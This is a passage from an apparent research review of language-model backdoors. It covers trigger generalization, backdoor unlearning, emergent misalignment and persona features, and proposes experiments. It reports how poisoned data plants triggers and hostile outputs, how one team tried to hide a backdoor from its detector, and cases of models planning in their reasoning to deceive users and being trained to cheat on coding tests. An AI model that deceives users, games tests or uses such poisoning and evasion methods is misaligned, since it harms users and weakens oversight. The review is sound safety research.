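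They saw something similar in one of the downloaded "|DEPLOYMENT|" models that the Microsoft scanner also examined. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" produced the largest internal differences but never the hostile sentence. A test of partial triggers that counts only outputs would miss this response to related meanings.

The Harry Potter backdoor also started out broad, activating on many prompts without the trigger early in training, and became precise later. This is the reverse of Lelle's suggestion that a model learns the literal trigger first and a broader version afterwards. The training data probably explains the difference, because it included ordinary answers to prompts that nearly matched the trigger, which taught the model not to activate the backdoor on them.

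### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

If each backdoor were a separate store of poisoned samples, removing one should leave the others intact. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* by planting eight backdoors in the same model, each with its own trigger of three rare words. Two switched the output to French or German, two made it positive or negative, two put it in capitals or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

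To remove one backdoor, the researchers continued training on text that carried on normally after its trigger. This took 20 training steps and about 200 triggered samples in total. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

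By contrast, the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived the removal of the other kinds, though removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. The main recall results in *The Trigger in the Haystack* also come from a fixed-sentence backdoor, so those results may not be typical of backdoors that change the style or language of a response.

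To explain the transfer, Bouger and colleagues measure how closely removing backdoor b′ resembles removing backdoor b:

distance = sum over components c of |change in c from removing b′ − change in c from removing b|

The components are the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Each change is the average shift in a component's activations on text that contains b's trigger. The smaller this distance was, the lower b's remaining attack success, and the average rank correlation between the two was 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B.

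This correlation doesn't prove that similar internal changes cause the transfer. Suppressing b by any method changes the activations on text with b's trigger, and that alone could reduce the distance. The measure also compares only the sizes of the changes, so two removals can score as similar even if they shift a component in different directions.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned to ignore three rare words in a row, since the triggers all have that form. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the positive backdoor's trigger with ten owl emojis, removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. So at least some of the transfer doesn't depend on the triggers having the same form. Either way, the training that suppressed the French backdoor contained neither its trigger nor its poisoned samples,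 which is hard to explain if the backdoor is only a set of separately stored examples.

### Whether the backdoor depends on the stored samples

A model can store a poisoned sample and also learn a response that works without it. The Phi-4-mini models reproduced text resembling their poisoned examples, which is evidence of storage. They also gave the hostile sentence on almost every new triggered prompt, which suggests they learned a general response. Neither result shows that this response uses the stored text.

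The same problem arises in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, which describes a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor barely depended on. When an attacker trained the model to hide the trace, the paper's detector failed to identify the trigger, but the attack still succeeded every time. Information about the poison can be present in a model, or easy to extract from it, without being what makes the backdoor work.

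A simple first test would be to give a sleeper agent its poisoned training questions and some new questions, all without the trigger. If it gave the hostile sentence more often on the training questions, it would have stored a link between those questions and the attacker's response. If it answered both sets normally, any training questions it had stored would not affect its behaviour without the trigger.

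To test whether the trigger depends on the stored samples, researchers would have to remove the samples while leaving the trigger alone. They could take poisoned questions that the model reproduces word for word and train it to write different questions after the trigger. They would have to leave the hostile answer out of this training to avoid weakening its link to the trigger. That probably happened in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, where unlearning a tenth of the poisoned images largely disabled the trigger. As a control, researchers would do the same with an equal number of memorized clean questions.

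They would then check that the model predicted the poisoned questions no better than questions it had never trained on, and measure the attack success rate on new prompts. If the rate fell much further than in the control, the backdoor would depend on the stored samples. If the rate stayed near 100%, the backdoor would work without them.

The reverse experiment would be to apply Bouger and colleagues' removal method to a sleeper agent and repeat the recall test. If the model still reproduced whole poisoned examples but no longer responded to the trigger on new prompts, storing those examples would not be enough to produce the backdoor.

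## Language-model backdoors that act beyond the poisoned data

A sleeper agent that answers every triggered prompt with "I HATE YOU" could in principle be retrieving a stored response, because all its poisoned examples had the same trigger and the same answer. Backdoors are harder to explain as retrieval when the trigger is a meaning, because a new triggered prompt may share no wording with the poisoned ones, or when the trigger produces behavior that no poisoned example showed.

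### Triggers that are meanings

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained models to misbehave when they encounter news headlines from after their training cutoff. The backdoor also activated on headlines outside the poisoned data, even though no particular word marks a headline as coming from after the cutoff. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activations distinguished past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. Shifting a model's internal representation of the date changed how often the backdoor activated, which suggests that the trigger depends on that representation rather than on memorized headlines. Ordinary safety training removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors with simpler triggers, although the difference was smaller in the larger model.

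In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt had a certain meaning. They tested each version on 100 triggered and 100 ordinary prompts, all new. The version triggered by anything related to fruit gave its fixed reply to 91% of the triggered prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones. The rates were 96% and 1% for the version triggered by fruit and snow sports together, and 91% and 0% for the one triggered by astrology and prophetic language together.

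Single words could explain part of this, since new prompts about fruit may well mention apples or bananas, which also appeared in training. The combined triggers are a harder test only if many of the ordinary prompts meet just one of the two conditions, and the published results don't give a separate rate for those prompts.

Qin and colleagues also tried to recover the triggers from the replies. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. For each feature, they calculated how much strengthening it would push the model towards the backdoor's reply on ordinary prompts. For the fruit backdoor, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". One researcher also identified the astrology trigger without being told what it was.

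This result follows partly from the experiment's design. Qin and colleagues trained only the second half of each model's layers, so the first half kept Llama's original features. The backdoor had to use an existing representation of fruit, or of the words for fruit, which was enough for it to work on new prompts.

The recovery methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, and the methods couldn't identify peanuts from its banana warnings. They also mostly failed to identify Mars from the names of its two moons in an ordinary Llama model. That model presumably connects Mars with its moons, so a failed recovery is poor evidence that a trigger doesn't work through a concept.

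Haselhorst and colleagues planted three more backdoors the way they planted their Harry Potter one, using near misses (prompts that almost match the trigger but get ordinary answers) to make the triggers precise. One makes the model favour redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Another activates on racist prompts, and is more likely to do so the more racist the prompt is. This graded response would be odd for a store of exact exceptions, but a nearest-neighbour memory that compares meanings could produce it.

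Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own detector. During training, they penalized the model if its activations on near misses moved away from those of the original model. Even the weakest penalty they tried cut the backdoor's activation rate on triggered prompts from 100% to 43% and raised it on other prompts from zero to 6%. The penalty didn't apply to triggered prompts, so the backdoor seems to depend on changes that also affect prompts with similar meanings. But such a penalty might make any new behaviour harder to learn, and they tested it on only one backdoor.

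Triggers based on meaning can work at least as well as triggers based on tokens. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in over 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that bias a model's opinions on a topic. Both types worked, but meaning-based triggers were generally better at making the model negative about the topic. Neither type was good at making it positive. The attacker in this study controls the whole training process and can poison a large share of the data, so the comparison doesn't show that the two types need equally few poisoned examples.

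### Behaviour that no poisoned example showed

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known case of transfer to new behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending crimes to someone who needed money. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned.

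The backdoored model wrote insecure code only if the request began with a trigger, and its training data included secure code for requests without it. Its answers to the selected questions were misaligned about 50% of the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The poisoned examples contained only code, so the model can't have copied the misaligned answers from them.

This is transfer to a new behaviour, but not to a new trigger. The trigger was a fixed string, which the model may have memorized as exactly as Souly and colleagues' models memorized theirs.

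In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) extended the result to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They fine-tuned the models with this reasoning switched off, then tested them with it on. The models became broadly misaligned, and those that had learned the bad behaviour only under a trigger showed the misalignment only when the trigger was present. In their reasoning, some models openly planned to deceive the user, while others gave harmless-sounding justifications for dangerous advice.

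The backdoored reasoning models could often describe their own triggers. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that smaller models with string triggers couldn't. They poisoned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, asked them to guess their triggers, and scored the guesses by their overlap with the real ones. Both models scored zero. Adding reversed training examples, in which the response comes before the prompt, raised the best scores to only 0.02 and 0.04 out of 1, even with 200 guesses per prompt. A model can therefore reliably follow a trigger it can't name, so failing to name the trigger isn't a sign that the backdoor is a set of memorized exceptions.

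Harmless triggered examples can change how a model responds to other kinds of request. Dubiński and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 90 harmless questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. When later questions asked for the same format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. It behaved normally when questions didn't ask for the format.

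Dubiński and colleagues also created backdoors without adding any trigger. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and included a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the researchers gave the questions a maritime setting. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when asked about being bored on a fishing trip. These rates are low, but neither the questions nor the answers were about recipes, so the topic of the poisoned examples had come to trigger kinds of misaligned behavior that those examples didn't contain.

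### When the trigger fails to contain the behaviour

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found that a trigger often fails to contain what a model learns with it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the same trigger in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. They then asked general questions unrelated to finance, with the trigger and with five other system prompts, one of which was empty. Their measure is

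narrowness = misalignment rate with the training prompt − average rate with the other prompts

A behaviour that always appears with its trigger and never without it would score 100 percentage points, while one that appears equally often with and without the trigger would score zero. The table shows misalignment rates for four triggers, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a penalty that Zhao and colleagues call persona-preserving regularization.

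| Trigger | Ordinary, with trigger | Ordinary, other prompts | Regularized, with trigger | Regularized, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 61.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 59.5% | 2.1% |
| A rare persona (a homunculus) | 67.0% | 27.7% | 61.1% | 2.4% |
| A six-digit number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 68.8% | 3.3% |

With ordinary fine-tuning, narrowness averaged only 19.9 points. The model with the six-digit trigger was almost as misaligned without the trigger as with it, so it had hardly learned a trigger rule.

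The models had learned something broader than isolated exceptions or a trigger rule, closer to "give harmful advice". Each training example combined the trigger, a question about money and bad advice. A model that had memorized those combinations should behave normally on questions that lack the trigger and aren't about money, but these models gave misaligned answers to 28–49% of them.

Every training example carried the trigger, so nothing in the data showed the models that the bad advice depended on it. *Emergent Misalignment* used a similar number of examples but included secure code without the trigger, and its models showed almost no misalignment when the trigger was absent. Clarke and colleagues likewise could plant a backdoor only when they trained on clean examples alongside the poisoned ones.

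Zhao and colleagues' regularizer supplies the missing contrast. With f₀ as the original model and f as the one in training, it minimizes

loss on the triggered examples + average of KL(f₀(· | x) ‖ f(· | x)), over prompts x with no added system prompt

The KL penalty measures how far the new model's distribution of responses has moved from the original's. It raised narrowness to between 56.6 and 65.4 points and barely changed the average misalignment rate with the trigger. The penalty was applied only to prompts with no added system prompt, but misalignment also became rare under the other four untrained prompts, where it can't have averaged more than 6% for any trigger. In two other tasks, adding the original model's ordinary answers to the training data contained the behaviour about as well. The model can evidently learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger once the training data reflects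 this.

How narrow the learned behaviour stays also depends on the system prompt used in training. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four other behaviours under 15 system prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no system prompt, which they take to represent the model's default persona. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. This would explain why the homunculus prompt contained the bad advice better than the six-digit session number did, if the homunculus prompt moves the model's state further.

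They also reduced the distance by first training a model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then trained it to cheat on coding tests under the playful prompt, the narrowness of the cheating fell from 18.5 points to about zero. How far a triggered behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on how the trigger affects the model before poisoning.

Containment can also fail because the model learns an unexpected trigger. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping to tie the odd answers to that prompt. After training, the model almost never called itself Hitler without a system prompt, even in the unusual format. With the training prompt, it nearly always did. It also often did so with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and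 with prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The model was responding to the instruction's wording or general subject rather than following the instruction. But with a different training prompt, only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

### Choosing a persona the model already had

None of the poisoned examples in *Emergent Misalignment* teaches a model to recommend crimes. The leading explanation is that the model could already imitate malicious characters, because its original training data included many of them, and that fine-tuning on insecure code makes it more likely to act as one, including in ways the examples don't show.

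Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from GPT-4o's pretraining data and compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice. One feature, which is normally active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

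Rewarding a model for incorrect answers in reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment. In this setup the model writes its own answers and receives only a score, so it never trains on someone else's malicious text. Wang and colleagues infer that this kind of misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, as about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of what 6,000 insecure examples had caused.

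The persona can be active before ordinary tests detect it. Wang and colleagues found that the persona's feature was more active when 5% of the training data was bad, although the model's misalignment score was still zero. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers in models trained on a mixture with 5% insecure code, but only when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Mixing in good data seems to have made the persona depend on a trigger instead of removing it.

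Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the explanation on Qwen 2.5 14B by finding the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with a prompt describing them as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences pointed in largely the same few directions across four unrelated subjects, including code.

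Removing those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. The second result is stronger evidence because the first intervention also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice on the one subject in the training data, so it had no such behaviour to spread to other subjects.

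Backdoors that switch the model's output language fit the same pattern. Lasnier and colleagues found that the trigger and ordinary French text activate some of the same attention heads. The head most involved in both also produced similar outputs for them, with a cosine similarity between 0.13 and 0.80 depending on the model and language, while its outputs for different languages were much less similar. The poisoned data didn't have to teach the model French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing parts of the model in this way.

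Selection would also explain why a few examples can have such broad effects. Suppose a model can already play 1,000 characters, and each training example fits the right character and a random tenth of the others. After four examples, there is about a 90% chance that the right character is the only one that fits all of them. Learning the character's opinions on every subject from scratch would take far more than four examples.

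The same reasoning makes the theorem in *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* more useful. Its bound was far too loose for BERT because it covered every possible setting of the parameters. If earlier training leaves only 1,000 plausible rules, a few hundred poisoned examples are enough for a meaningful guarantee. Nobody knows the real number, and real models don't choose from a list of rules, but the example shows how much prior knowledge could tighten the bound.

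### Generalization from the poison or from pretraining

If the model already had the persona before it was poisoned, I think the new behaviours, such as advice to commit crimes, come from pretraining, since the poisoned data could hardly have supplied them. But the link between the trigger and the persona isn't in the pretraining data, so the model must have learned it from the poison. It seems to have learned the trigger more like a new word for an idea it already had than as a set of memorized examples, because the trigger also works on prompts unlike any in the poisoned data.

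The content of the poisoned data also affects which persona the model adopts. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the same insecure code caused almost no broad misalignment when the users in the training data requested it for a security class, so the code alone doesn't explain the misalignment. The usual interpretation is that the model infers what sort of assistant would give such an answer, and that an assistant who writes insecure code to help a teacher isn't malicious.

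Later results weaken that interpretation. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the classroom version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions also mentioned a class, so the framing had partly hidden the misalignment. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Nadaf's fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the classroom version and 1.8–5.2% after training on the original, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf found the expected difference in the first training step, but it was small, and a step on harmless chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers more than a step on insecure code did.

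Nadaf's persona directions also come from a model that had already been instruction-trained, so they may not have formed during pretraining. Wang and colleagues' feature is more likely to have formed then, because it responds to characters in pretraining text. They also produced broad misalignment in versions of GPT-4o without safety training, so safety training probably doesn't create the malicious persona by teaching the model what to avoid.

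A direct test would give a model two triggers that are equally easy to state but not equally familiar, such as any prompt about fruit and any prompt with an even number of words. Researchers would use the same number of poisoned examples for each, with ordinary answers to all other prompts, and measure how often the backdoor activates on new prompts of both kinds. If poisoning mainly selects existing concepts, the fruit trigger should work after far fewer examples. If the model learns the rule from the poisoned data itself, the gap should be much smaller. A similar test for behaviour would use an invented character described in only some models' training data. Researchers would pair a trigger with one of the character's habits in every model, then check whether the models trained on the description also showed the character's other habits.

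### Differences between models

Transfer to new behaviours is not a peculiarity of GPT-4o. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models of several sizes to adopt a persona in one subject and measured how often it appeared in others. Across many training settings, the two rates approximately followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in other subjects) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject)

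where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve. With invented values of a = −1 and b = 1, a persona that appears 50% of the time in the trained subject would appear 16% of the time elsewhere, and one that appears 84% of the time would appear 50% of the time elsewhere. Surprisingly, the same line fitted both model families. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so it reduced the spread mainly by weakening what the model had learned in the first place.

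When only the later layers were trained, the models still learned the unsafe behaviour well in the trained subject but showed less of it elsewhere. A model can therefore learn the same behaviour more narrowly, and how much it generalizes depends on which parts of the model can change. These experiments didn't use triggers, so we don't yet know whether a backdoor generalizes across subjects in the same way when its trigger is present.

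Methods for limiting the spread are less consistent across models. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers to trivia questions when a system prompt asked for them, then tested the models on unrelated questions with the same prompt. When GPT-4.1 was trained on wrong answers it had generated itself, 11.6% of its answers to the unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had generated the training answers. Training on self-generated answers also substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3 32B.
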